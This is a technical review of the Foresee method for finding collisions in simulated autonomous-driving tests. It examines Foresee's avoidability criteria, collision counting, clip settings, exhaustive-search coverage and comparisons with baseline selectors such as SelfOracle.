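Tran and colleagues compare the software with a model of a careful human driver, published by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Once the driver perceives a hazard, they take 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brake. Deceleration then builds up to 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds. If this driver would avoid the collision, Tran and colleagues class it as avoidable. In one set of cases, where the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h and an oncoming car starts a U-turn at 10 km/h, the driver stops in time from 16 metres but not from 15. The modelled driver never steers around a hazard, so some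 collisions classed as unavoidable may be avoidable.

Tran and colleagues then tested eight driving systems, including InterFuser and TransFuser in CARLA, on cases just inside the avoidable range. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. When an oncoming car swerved out of its lane, TransFuser crashed in all 18 runs and InterFuser in 17, while LAV, another end-to-end model, avoided the car every time. LAV did worse with U-turns. In the U-turn cases where the ego vehicle was one lane further from the oncoming traffic, LAV and InterFuser crashed in all six runs and TransFuser in one. Every case had at least one run without a collision, which supports classifying the cases as avoidable.

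These results show that both of Foresee's main test subjects can fail to react to a car that leaves its lane, even with enough time to brake. A collision with a swerving NPC is therefore not automatically an unfair test. But the oncoming cars in this experiment moved sideways at only 1 to 1.4 metres per second, and an NPC with its steering at full lock can move sideways much faster.

The same reference driver would be easy to apply to Foresee's clips. Tran and colleagues put InterFuser's top speed at about 5 metres per second. From that speed, the careful driver stops 2.1 seconds and 8.8 metres after perceiving the hazard. Even a six-second clip allows three seconds before the risky point. Braking should therefore prevent a collision if the hazard is visible from the start of the clip, but not if an NPC swerves into the car's path one second before contact.

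#### Limits on braking and space

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, remove impossible cases before the test. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each collision, and leave out every case that requires harder braking than human drivers achieved in recorded traffic. For cars that cut in, they use 11,701 recorded examples. Autoware still failed 8 of the 14 driving skills they tested, so a tester can exclude impossible cases and still find plenty of failures.

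Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a looser rule. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is the car's speed in metres per second. By this rule, 60 percent of the collisions that their tool provoked with CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable. The share was 40 percent when the car drove at the 60 mph speed limit and 80 percent when it drove a fifth slower.

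The rule includes no reaction time and ignores where the other vehicle came from. If a car waiting on an empty road is hit from behind, the rule counts the collision as "avoidable" because the road ahead is clear, unless the tester uses the tool's option to exclude rear impacts. Ghazal and colleagues accept that the measure is only weak evidence of a correctable fault. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports an even higher share of avoidable collisions, more than 90 percent, but it assumes an ideal driver who acts about two seconds before impact. Because the share depends so much on the assumed driver, none of these percentages can be applied to Foresee.

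### Several collisions, perhaps one fault

The four child tests at a risky point share a start and a route, so they can easily expose the same weakness four times. If two risky points are a few frames apart, their eight tests can expose it eight times. A count of failures can therefore be much higher than the number of faults. DriveFuzz, for example, found 19 misbehaviors in Autoware, but they came from only three defects.

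InterFuser's 94 collisions fall into ten combinations of scenario and collision type, with lateral collisions in Scenarios 4, 7 and 8 accounting for 60 of the 94. Collisions of the same type can have different causes, so the ten combinations don't necessarily correspond to ten faults. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare two similar collisions. In one the car was accelerating, which was clearly wrong, and in the other it was trying to slow down. Their fuzzer therefore looks for new combinations of scene, action and violation. On Apollo it found 98.4 distinct violations on average, against 42.4 for the best of the other tools.

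*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of distinct collision types instead. Its method found up to 12 in a single run on Apollo, twice as many as earlier tools. This count is harder to inflate by repeating one crash, but it depends on how finely the tester divides the types.

Sorting collisions into very fine categories makes almost every one look new. Ghazal and colleagues describe each scene by the positions and approximate speeds of two NPCs at six moments, and report about 404 unique failure clusters from about 408 collisions per run. A slightly faster NPC at one of the six moments may change the description without revealing anything new about the driving software.

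Corso and colleagues compare the paths the road users took. They cut each path into the same number of segments and measure the average distance between the centres of matching segments. Their search gives a higher reward to a collision whose paths are far from those of earlier collisions. By this measure, two child tests at the same risky point would usually be near-duplicates.

The simplest improvement for Foresee would be to count each risky point once, however many of its child tests end in a collision. Liu and colleagues similarly run each case three times and count it as a failure if any run ends in a collision. The number of runs has to stay fixed, because a case with a 10 percent chance of a collision per run has a 27 percent chance of being counted as a failure with three runs and a 34 percent chance with four.

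Even with a clear rule, it is easy to confuse the count of cases with the count of runs. Liu and colleagues report a collision rate of 71.24 percent for Autoware over 51 cases in which an oncoming vehicle enters its lane. The table describes this as a percentage of cases, but no whole number of cases out of 51 gives 71.24 percent, while 109 of 153 runs matches it.

To count faults, a developer would have to change the driving software and see which collisions disappear. This is feasible for InterFuser's hand-written safety controller. If a better projection of other cars' movements removed 40 of the 94 collisions, the developer could reasonably count those 40 as one fault. Weaknesses in the network are harder to separate, because retraining can change how the model drives in every situation.

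### Collisions that the sensor misses

All of these counts rely on CARLA's collision sensor. The earlier check by Kim and colleagues covered only impacts from behind. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched for collisions that the sensor misses and found 473 in 36 hours.

The fuzzer starts with a scene that is certain to end in a collision, such as a car travelling at 20 metres per second behind another travelling at 10. It gradually changes the angle, speed and distance of the approach. After each run, it checks the three-dimensional boxes that enclose the two road users. If the boxes overlap by more than a threshold and the sensor has reported nothing, the fuzzer records an ignored collision. The 473 cases belong to ten types. Many were light scrapes, but in some the car knocked over a cyclist or a pedestrian.

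The sensor missed glancing contacts most often. With pedestrians crossing the road, it missed about 3 percent of collisions when the car drove straight ahead, and 27 to 40 percent at the largest angles. These rates are much higher than in ordinary testing because the fuzzer was searching for misses. When Fu and colleagues added the same box check to DriveFuzz, the check found only 12 collisions in 36 hours that the sensor had missed. These were of three types, and made up 1 to 3 percent of the tests for each type.

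Overlapping boxes do not prove contact, because the box around a cyclist contains a lot of empty space. However, CARLA's developers confirmed all the ignored collisions and have fixed some of the bugs.

Fu and colleagues tested CARLA 0.9.13, while Naziri and colleagues used the older 0.9.10.1. If the older version has the same bugs, Foresee probably misses some scrapes along the side of the car and so undercounts lateral collisions. The bugs could also affect the choice of routes. If the ego vehicle scraped another car in the original drive and the sensor missed it, Foresee would treat the drive as collision-free. A child test could then repeat the scrape at a slightly different angle, and Foresee would report it as a new failure.

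A tester could check for both errors without running more simulations. Foresee logs each road user's position throughout the drive, so a tester who also had the vehicles' dimensions and headings could apply the box check to the original drives and the clips.

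## Clip duration and number of points

The number of collisions Foresee finds depends partly on the length of its clips and the number of risky points it may test on each route. Naziri and colleagues varied both settings in their main experiment, which used the 103 collision-free routes for InterFuser and the 111 for TransFuser. They cut clips of 6 or 10 seconds and tested at most one, two or four points per route. Each point had four child tests, and they ran the whole experiment three times.

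Naziri and colleagues expected longer clips and more points to make Foresee less effective, because the method concentrates on the riskiest moments. A longer clip adds driving less related to the near miss, and the forecaster rates each additional point as less dangerous. With InterFuser, the opposite happened. The table gives the average number of collisions per repetition and the number of points tested, using the unrounded InterFuser averages from their 2024 draft.

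| Model and clip duration | Up to 1 point per route | Up to 2 points | Up to 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, 6 s | 16.3 from 91 points | 41 from 179 | 73 from 275 |
| InterFuser, 10 s | 24 from 88 | 57 from 174 | 93.7 from 274 |
| TransFuser, 6 s | 3 from 78 | 5 from 128 | 8 from 173 |
| TransFuser, 10 s | 13 from 81 | 22 from 132 | 28 from 179 |

For InterFuser, collisions per point rose from 0.18 at the smallest setting to 0.34 at the largest. For TransFuser, they stayed near 0.04 with six-second clips and near 0.16 with ten-second clips, however many points Foresee tested. In their summary, Naziri and colleagues report TransFuser's range as 15.6 to 16.7 percent, which leaves out the six-second clips.

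They call ten seconds and four points the "best trade-off" for InterFuser. But these are the highest values they tried, and collisions per point were still rising, so the best setting may lie outside the range they tested.

### What each additional point adds

The averages above combine the top-ranked points with lower-ranked ones. Subtracting one column from the next separates them. With ten-second clips, raising the limit from one point to two added 86 points and 33 collisions for InterFuser, or 0.38 collisions per added point.

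This subtraction works only if the larger settings include the same tests as the smaller ones, which they almost certainly do. The published total of 34,416 simulations is exactly the number required to run Foresee and the two baselines once each with up to four points. Separate runs with one or two points would have made the total higher.

| Collisions per point | Top-ranked point | Second-ranked point | Third and fourth |
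|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, 6 s | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| InterFuser, 10 s | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| TransFuser, 6 s | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| TransFuser, 10 s | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The top-ranked points don't have the highest yield in any row, so the forecaster doesn't seem to rank the points well. As a group, the points still seem useful for testing InterFuser, since randomly chosen places gave it only about 33 collisions in the same number of ten-second tests.

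Only some routes have a third or fourth point, which is one reason for caution. Those routes had several NPCs come close, so they are probably more dangerous than the others throughout. A third-ranked point at a crowded junction could easily be riskier than the top-ranked point on a quiet street, even if the forecaster ranked the points on each route correctly.

Many routes had fewer than four points. With ten-second clips, InterFuser had 100 third- and fourth-ranked points, so at most 50 of its 103 routes could have had both. For TransFuser, at most 23 of 111 routes could have. Some points are also missing because their clips did not run. In Scenario 7, Foresee tested 14 second-ranked points but only 11 top-ranked ones, although a route can't have a second-ranked point without a top-ranked one. Naziri and colleagues count 297 clips for InterFuser before the experiment, about 22 more than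 appear in the results, and invalid clips would explain that difference too.

Comparing top-ranked with second-ranked points avoids most of this problem, because nearly all InterFuser routes with a top-ranked point also had a second-ranked one. The second-ranked points still produced more collisions with both clip durations (25 against 16 and 33 against 24), which is the best evidence that the order did not help.

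The results for single scenarios are much less regular. In Scenario 3, where other road users cross in front of the car, the order worked with ten-second clips. The 15 top-ranked points gave 5.7 collisions and the 15 second-ranked points gave 2.7. Scenario 7, where an NPC runs a red light, gave opposite results for the two durations:

| InterFuser, Scenario 7 | Top-ranked points | Third and fourth |
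|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 7.3 collisions from 12 points | 2.3 from 14 |
| 10 s | 0.7 from 11 | 15 from 16 |

The forecaster chose the points from the same logs in both cases, so the difference must come from the clips. A ten-second clip restarts the drive two seconds earlier than a six-second one. In this scenario, those two seconds could change the colour of the traffic light when the ego vehicle arrives, or whether the NPC still runs the red light at the right time. Without Scenario 7, InterFuser's yields with ten-second clips are 0.30 for the top-ranked points, 0.38 for the second-ranked and 0.26 for the rest. The high yield of the third and fourth points in the overall results therefore depends on one scenario with 14 routes.

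The order is probably poor because the forecaster gives priority to pedestrians, whose movements neither mutation directly changes. Listing the collisions by rank and type of road user would test this explanation, and Foresee's logs should contain the necessary data.

For TransFuser, Naziri and colleagues see "diminishing returns" in the ten-second results. The third and fourth points, 47 in total, produced 6 collisions. At the rate of the top-ranked points, they would have produced 7.5, and that difference is too small to show a decline. They also suggest that one or two points are enough for TransFuser because it is "more failure-prone" than InterFuser. But TransFuser had far fewer collisions than InterFuser in these tests, and a limit of one point would have missed more than half of TransFuser's collisions.

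Adding points also makes the method less selective, because four ten-second clips can cover up to 40 seconds of a 48-second drive. If two points are less than ten seconds apart, their clips overlap, and the second may only repeat a collision found in the first.

### What a longer clip adds

With up to four points, ten-second clips gave InterFuser 28 percent more collisions than six-second clips. The longer clips contain 67 percent more of the original drive, so there were fewer collisions per second of clip. By that measure, Naziri and colleagues were right to expect longer clips to dilute the results, although each longer clip was more likely to end in a collision.

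TransFuser's collisions rose from 8 to 28, and three quarters of the increase came from Scenario 3, which went from 2 to 17. Scenarios 8 and 9, the left and right turns through traffic, had almost no collisions with either duration. Naziri and colleagues report that TransFuser also had a negligible number of collisions in six-second clips with the other selection methods, which suggests that the problem was the short clips rather than the choice of risky points. In a preprint of the 2026 paper, they called six seconds "not ideal for testing Transfuser", but they do not explain why it works so badly.

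The longer clips may produce more collisions because the car needs more time to return to normal driving after a restart, or because they include other encounters. A ten-second clip has two more seconds before the risky point and two more after it, and the published totals do not show whether the extra collisions came from the added time before or after.

The nominal duration is also a poor guide to how long a clip runs, since six-second clips average 15 seconds and ten-second clips average 30. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the simulator shuts down a route if the driving software takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, or if the route takes too long, but not if the car collides with something. If Foresee uses these standard rules, a car wedged against another vehicle could keep a ten-second clip running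 for three minutes, and a few such clips could raise the average.

Only a few such cases would be needed. Assuming the simulator runs at about real-time speed, the average would be 30 seconds if 5 percent of the ten-second clips ran for 180 seconds and the rest for 22. That assumption can be checked, because CARLA records simulated time and computing time separately. A sample record on the rules page lists 85.55 seconds of "game" time and 21.03 seconds of "system" time for one route. Publishing both numbers for Foresee's clips would show how much extra driving they contained.

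### Collisions per hour

A tester with a fixed set of drives will want as many collisions as possible from each, but one with limited computing time will care more about collisions per hour. For InterFuser, shorter clips produce slightly more collisions per hour. With up to four points, Naziri and colleagues calculate 15.53 per hour for six-second clips (73 in 4.7 hours) and 14.64 for ten-second clips (93.67 in 6.4 hours).

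The run times behind these rates do not fully agree with the reported averages. The 4.7 hours for six-second clips fit about 1,100 tests of 15 seconds each, but the 6.4 hours for ten-second clips imply 21 seconds per test rather than the reported 30. If those tests did take 30 seconds each, the six-second clips would have a large lead. The time axis in the published plot of InterFuser's collisions extends to 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours, which also suggests that 6.4 hours is too low. The 30-second average may include longer tests, such as those of the baselines.

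Neither rate includes the time taken by the original drives. This is reasonable if the tester has already run them for another purpose, but otherwise that time matters. Kim and colleagues report an average of 150 seconds per drive for DriveFuzz. At that rate, InterFuser's 103 routes would add roughly 4.3 hours.

| How the hours are counted (InterFuser, up to 4 points) | Collisions per hour, 6 s | Collisions per hour, 10 s |
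|---|---|---|
| Published hours | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 15 and 30 seconds per test | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| Published hours plus original drives | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 15 and 30 seconds per test plus original drives | 8.2 | 6.9 |

The better duration for InterFuser therefore depends on which run time is correct and whether the time for the original drives is counted. For TransFuser, ten-second clips are better in either case. Even at 30 seconds per test, they give about 4.9 collisions per hour, compared with 2.8 for six-second clips.

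Including the time spent on the original drives also favours testing more points, since each drive takes the same time to run however many clips the tester takes from it. If each ten-second clip takes 30 seconds to run, InterFuser's rate would be about 3.3 collisions per hour with one point per route and 6.9 with up to four.

### The exhaustive search

Naziri and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser to estimate how many collisions Foresee misses. The search treats every second of a drive except the opening seconds as a risky point. A 48-second drive gives 45 six-second clips or 43 ten-second clips. With four child tests per clip, the search runs 180 or 172 tests per route, whereas Foresee runs at most 16.

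The search found 271 collisions with six-second clips and 233 with ten-second clips. Naziri and colleagues define coverage as the number of Foresee's collisions divided by these totals.

| Scenario | Foresee and exhaustive search, 6 s | Coverage | Foresee and exhaustive search, 10 s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 and 51 | 26% | 13.3 and 34.7 | 38% |
| 4 | 31.3 and 128.3 | 24% | 39 and 77.7 | 50% |
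| 7 | 16.3 and 66.3 | 25% | 21.7 and 68 | 32% |
| 8 | 7 and 18 | 39% | 14.3 and 46.3 | 31% |
| 9 | 5 and 7.3 | 68% | 5.3 and 6.7 | 80% |
| All | 73 and 271 | 26.94% | 93.7 and 233.3 | 40.14% |

The clips of the exhaustive search overlap, so it tests the same encounter many times, and it does not follow that Foresee found 40 percent of the near misses. If a van passes close to the ego vehicle at second 20, the six-second clips centred on seconds 17 to 23 all include that moment. These seven clips have 28 child tests, and each could end in a collision with the van. With ten-second clips, 11 clips include the encounter, and they have 44 child tests.

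Foresee tests the encounter with the van only four times. If all four tests ended in a collision, Foresee's coverage of the encounter would be 4 out of 28, or 14 percent, even though it had found the near miss. For ten-second clips it would be 9 percent. Low coverage can therefore mean that Foresee missed dangerous moments or that it tested them less often. Naziri and colleagues could distinguish the two by grouping the collisions from the exhaustive search by encounter and counting how many of those encounters Foresee also turned into a collision.

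The results are better evidence of how well the forecaster concentrates testing on risky moments. If the drives lasted 48 seconds on average, as in Naziri and colleagues' example, Foresee ran about 6 percent as many clips as the exhaustive search. It found 27 percent as many collisions with six-second clips and 40 percent as many with ten-second clips. Foresee therefore found roughly four to six times as many collisions per clip as the exhaustive search, which also tests stretches of empty road.

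Naziri and colleagues treat the exhaustive totals as an upper bound and as "ground truth". Four random mutations per second can't establish an upper bound, because further draws could produce more collisions. The ten-second search also found 14 percent fewer collisions than the six-second search, and in Scenario 4 the number fell from 128 to 78. This is strange because the two searches restart the drive from nearly the same moments. For example, a six-second clip centred on second 40 and a ten-second clip centred on second 42 both start at second 37. Since the ten-second clips run four seconds longer, they should produce at least as many collisions, apart from chance and a few small differences in the clips.

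One possible explanation is that the ten-second search ran far fewer tests, perhaps because many clips were invalid. It took 66.5 hours and the six-second search took 64, although each ten-second clip should take much longer. The six-second search had time for about 15,400 tests at 15 seconds each, while the ten-second search had time for only 8,000 to 11,400 at 21 to 30 seconds each. Naziri and colleagues do not publish the number of tests for either search.

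Foresee's coverage rose from about 27 percent to 40.14 percent partly because the exhaustive search found fewer collisions with ten-second clips. If the search had found 271 with each duration, Foresee's coverage with ten-second clips would have been 35 percent.

Foresee's advantage in speed is clearer than its coverage. The exhaustive search found 4.2 collisions per hour with six-second clips and 3.5 with ten-second clips. Naziri and colleagues calculate that Foresee is 270 and 318 percent more efficient, respectively, which means it found collisions 3.7 and 4.2 times as fast. The exact factor is uncertain because the run times reported for the exhaustive search also conflict. Two searches of 64 and 66.5 hours, repeated three times, would take about 16 days, but the reported total is 43 days. Foresee was between about three and ten times as fast, depending on which run times are used for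 each method.

### How much three repetitions can settle

Several of the differences above are small, and CARLA does not always give the same result twice. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured this variation in CARLA 0.9.10.1, the version that Foresee's developers used. They ran TransFuser++, a later relative of TransFuser, ten times through each of 128 scenarios without changing anything. The number of infractions differed between runs in 31.3 percent of the scenarios. Collisions with other vehicles and route timeouts varied most often.

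In one of these scenarios, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. The ego vehicle passed safely in some runs, and in others the two cars blocked each other or collided. Osikowicz and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulator, because the driving model's weights were fixed and they could control the model's randomness.

Those scenarios took around five minutes to run, which gives small deviations more time to grow than a short clip does, but short clips also vary between runs. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a newer version of CARLA on 220 routes of about 150 metres. Runs of the same route varied considerably within the first ten seconds, and 43.6 percent of the routes gave different results when repeated.

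For Foresee, how collisions cluster matters at least as much. Over three repetitions with ten-second clips, InterFuser had 72 collisions at its top-ranked points and 99 at its second-ranked points. If each collision were an independent event, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so 27 would be fairly unusual. But each point is tested 12 times over the three repetitions, always with the same start and route, so three very dangerous points could account for the whole difference. The data therefore do not support the forecaster's order, but they also do not show that the reverse order would be better.

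The increase from 8 to 28 collisions for TransFuser is harder to attribute to chance because it appears at all three limits on the number of points. However, the larger limits include the tests from the smaller ones, so the three results are not independent. Naziri and colleagues report no significance tests between clip durations or between numbers of points.

### Settings the experiment left fixed

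Naziri and colleagues always used clips with equal time before and after the risky point. Two more experiments, one with 5 seconds before and 3 after and one with 3 before and 5 after, would show where the benefit of longer clips comes from. An earlier start may help by giving the simulation time to settle after the restart, while a later end may add many collisions that have little to do with the risky point. Naziri and colleagues logged when each failure occurred, so they could already get a partial answer by counting how many collisions happened within a few seconds of the planned encounter and how many happened much later.

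They also tested only 6 and 10 seconds. They report that shorter clips were likely to be invalid and argue that longer ones would lose the benefit of reusing a drive. Reusing a drive already saves less time than the nominal durations suggest. A clip that runs for 30 seconds takes 80 percent less time than a full 150-second drive, whereas one that really ran for 10 seconds would take 93 percent less. An eight-second clip might be a better compromise for InterFuser, but nobody has tested it.

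Raising the limit above four points would affect only the routes with more than four NPCs on the forecaster's list. Unless many clips failed to run, these are at most about half of InterFuser's routes and a fifth of TransFuser's. Since the third and fourth points were still productive for InterFuser, the fifth and sixth might be too. But their clips would overlap more with earlier ones, so the number of new near misses would probably grow more slowly than the number of collisions.

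The number of child tests per point stayed at four. In the earlier example, a fifth of InterFuser's 274 points have a 42 percent chance of a collision in each test and the rest have none. The first test at every point would then expose about 23 dangerous points, the second 13 more, the third 8 and the fourth between 4 and 5. If the dangerous points follow this pattern, a tester with limited time should run fewer child tests per point and use the time saved to test more routes.

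Naziri and colleagues could check this without running new simulations. They could count how many points had a collision in the first test, the first two and the first three, and compare these counts with the total for all four.

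## Other ways of choosing the moment, and how they compare

Foresee's forecaster is useful only if its clips produce more collisions than clips cut at other moments. To test this, Naziri and colleagues replaced the forecaster with three simpler selectors and left the clipping and mutations unchanged. Other researchers have developed ways to find critical moments, but nobody has compared them with Foresee.

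### Random places, unfamiliar images and nearby traffic

The random selector picks waypoints along the original route and cuts a clip around each one. It samples by location rather than by time, so it probably picks few moments when the car is standing still.

SelfOracle looks for unfamiliar camera images. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it as a warning system for a moving car. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns from images of normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an original image x and a rebuilt image x′, the error is

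d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) · Σ(x − x′)²,

where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over all pixels and channels. In the original tool, an error above a threshold triggers an alarm. Naziri and colleagues instead average the error over each stretch between two waypoints and rank the stretches by that average. They describe their threshold of 0.95 as the expected false-alarm rate, which would flag almost all ordinary driving. They probably mean a rate of 5 percent, one of the settings in the original experiments.

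The proximity selector keeps only the forecaster's distance filter and takes the nearby NPCs in order of appearance.

### Where Foresee's lead comes from

With ten-second clips and up to four points per route, Foresee found the most collisions for both driving models. The collision counts are averages over three repetitions.

| Selector | InterFuser, 1,116 tests | TransFuser, 695 tests |
|---|---|---|
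| Random waypoints | 32.67 | 20.67 |
| SelfOracle | 65.00 | 23.34 |
| Foresee | 93.66 | 28.33 |

For the two models combined, Foresee found 128.70 percent more collisions than random selection and 38.09 percent more than SelfOracle. In the 2024 draft, Naziri and colleagues reported figures of 124.14 and 63.87 percent, so the lead over SelfOracle has since shrunk.

The totals hide large differences between scenarios.

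| Model and scenarios | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, 4 and 7 | 19.0 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| InterFuser, 3, 8 and 9 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 33.0 |
| TransFuser, 3 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 17.0 |
| TransFuser, all others | 15.0 | 9.7 | 11.3 |

With InterFuser, SelfOracle did about as well as Foresee when an obstacle appeared after a turn (Scenario 4) or an NPC ran a red light (Scenario 7). In the other three scenarios, it did worse than random selection. This may be partly because SelfOracle uses only the front camera, while much of the danger in the turns of Scenarios 8 and 9 comes from the side.

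With TransFuser, Foresee's entire lead over random selection comes from Scenario 3, where other road users cross in front of the car. Random selection found more collisions than Foresee in the other scenarios combined. These results do not support Naziri and colleagues' claim that they show Foresee's effectiveness "across all scenarios".

SelfOracle and Foresee also found different types of collision. In Scenario 4 with InterFuser, 32 of SelfOracle's 40 collisions were rear collisions, while 26 of Foresee's 39 were lateral. With TransFuser, SelfOracle found about twice as many pedestrian collisions as Foresee (13.67 against 7), even though Foresee ranks crossing pedestrians first. A tester with enough time could therefore benefit from using both.

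### Are the differences statistically significant?

Naziri and colleagues compared Foresee with each of these two baselines for all six combinations of clip duration and number of points. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another. Across many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the team also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance.

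| Comparison | Significant after correction | Range of effect sizes (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Foresee and SelfOracle | 1 of 6 | 0.53–0.92 |
| InterFuser, Foresee and random | 3 of 6 | 0.54–1.70 |
| TransFuser, Foresee and SelfOracle | 0 of 6 | 0.30–0.69 |
| TransFuser, Foresee and random | 0 of 6 | 0.11–0.36 |

According to the paper's text, Foresee differed significantly from both baselines for "most configurations" with InterFuser. This seems to describe the results before the correction.

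Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 0.11 for TransFuser comes from the ten-second clips with up to four points. If the results are normally distributed, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly drawn Foresee result would be higher than a random-selection result about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

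The paper does not say what counts as one result in these tests. It can't be the total from each repetition, because with three totals per selector the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Naziri and colleagues must have compared smaller units, such as single routes or scenarios. If they counted three repetitions of one route as three independent results, the tests overstate the evidence. But the rank-sum test also ignores that all the selectors used the same routes, so a paired test might have detected more differences.

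The evidence that Foresee beats random selection is therefore reasonably good for InterFuser but weak for TransFuser. Foresee's lead over SelfOracle is uncertain for both models.

### The proximity test

The proximity selector did much worse than Foresee with InterFuser. With TransFuser it found more collisions in total but needed more than twice as many points.

| Up to four points per route | Proximity only | Foresee |
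|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 30 collisions from 335 points | 93 from 274 |
| TransFuser | 34 from 384 | 28 from 179 |

Naziri and colleagues conclude that the full ranking makes the search more efficient. But both selectors should have yielded about the same number of points, because both start with the distance filter, and the forecaster, as described, removes no NPCs after that. On a route with four or fewer nearby NPCs, both would test the same moments, so a change of order is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in collisions.

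The proximity selector may have used a wider filter. The paper mentions only "a set radius", and if this was 50 metres for vehicles as well as pedestrians, the list would include many harmless cars. That would explain why the proximity selector found fewer collisions per point than random selection (0.09 against 0.12 for both models). If its clips did start close to other traffic, their low yield would count in Foresee's favour, because it would suggest that restarting a drive near other vehicles does not by itself cause many collisions.

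The two lists were nearly the same length in Scenarios 3 and 7 with InterFuser, and Foresee still did much better, with 35 collisions from 100 points against the proximity selector's 10 from 98. With TransFuser, the proximity selector did better in Scenarios 7, 8 and 9, with 18 collisions from 188 points against Foresee's 2 from 64. A cleaner test would rank the same list of points once by risk level and once by distance.

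### Was SelfOracle a fair opponent?

According to the paper, Naziri and colleagues trained SelfOracle on 151 images recorded at 20 frames per second. That is less than eight seconds of driving, far too little to learn what a whole town looks like. The paper's next sentence mentions 125,000 images at 2 frames per second and describes the size of the training set as in line with earlier work. Stocco and colleagues used 124,638 images. The most likely explanation is a missing "k", since 151,000 images would be sensible and would cover about two hours of driving.

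Naziri and colleagues defend the baseline by saying that they followed standard guidelines and that their version "performs competitively". They could not use InterFuser's original training data or an existing version of SelfOracle, which was built for a different simulator. Andrea Stocco, who led the work on SelfOracle, also helped develop Foresee, so a careless implementation is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that the error of their SelfOracle may have little to do with which views InterFuser handles poorly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) points out that SelfOracle uses no information from inside the driving network. It works because its autoencoder and the driving network learn from the same images, so a view that is unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to the other. Naziri and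 colleagues trained the autoencoder on their own images of Town10, so its error shows how unusual a view is for that town, not necessarily how unfamiliar it is to InterFuser.

SelfOracle was also built for a different task. Stocco and colleagues tested it on networks that had to keep a car on the road as darkness, rain, snow or fog set in. It predicted 77 percent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. All of Foresee's main tests took place in sunshine on a familiar map, where the danger comes from other road users.

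A more recent experiment suggests that SelfOracle can still be useful in traffic. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) adapted it to Apollo in CARLA and tested it at a junction without protected turns. When a frame from the last three seconds before a collision was compared with a safe frame, SelfOracle scored the dangerous frame as riskier about 90 percent of the time, and time-to-collision did so 66 percent of the time. SelfOracle was therefore a reasonable baseline for Foresee, although the version that Foresee outperformed may not have been a strong one.

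Another difference between the two selectors is that the forecaster uses exact positions from the simulator, while SelfOracle has only camera images. A tester working in a simulator has no reason to ignore the positions, so it would be more informative to compare the forecaster with other measures computed from the same log, such as post-encroachment time.

### Time-to-failure curves

Naziri and colleagues also report that Foresee is 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle and 2.49 times as fast as random selection. These speeds are ratios of the areas under curves that plot the total number of collisions each selector had found against time. The area is larger if a selector finds more collisions or finds them earlier. InterFuser accounts for about nine tenths of the combined area, so the overall ratios mostly reflect the results for that model.

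If two selectors run for the same time and each finds collisions at a steady rate, the ratio of the areas equals the ratio of the collision counts. For InterFuser and SelfOracle, both ratios are 1.44, so the curve gives no information beyond the count. An area ratio of 1.42 does not mean that Foresee reaches a given number of collisions 1.42 times as fast.

The order of the tests could also affect the areas. The last column of the next table shows what the ratios would be if the tests ran scenario by scenario in numerical order, each test took the same time, and collisions occurred at a steady rate within each scenario.

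| Foresee compared with | Ratio of collisions | Published ratio of areas | Ratio of areas if run in scenario order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, InterFuser | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Random, InterFuser | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| SelfOracle, TransFuser | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| Random, TransFuser | 1.37 | 1.74 | 1.78 |

For TransFuser, Foresee's lead over random selection is larger by area than by count. Scenario order alone could produce almost the same ratio, because 17 of Foresee's 28 collisions were in Scenario 3, so the larger lead by area may not mean that Foresee finds collisions earlier. The paper does not give the order. Shuffling the routes and repeating the calculation would show whether Foresee still finds collisions earlier.

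### Newer failure predictors

Several newer predictors could replace SelfOracle in this comparison. Grewal and colleagues measure the driving network's own uncertainty in two ways. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time. A deep ensemble uses several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting values. In both methods, a wide spread in the resulting steering angles indicates uncertainty. In the lane-keeping simulator that Stocco and colleagues used, the two methods detected 6 to 15 percent more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, an earlier predictor based on attention maps.

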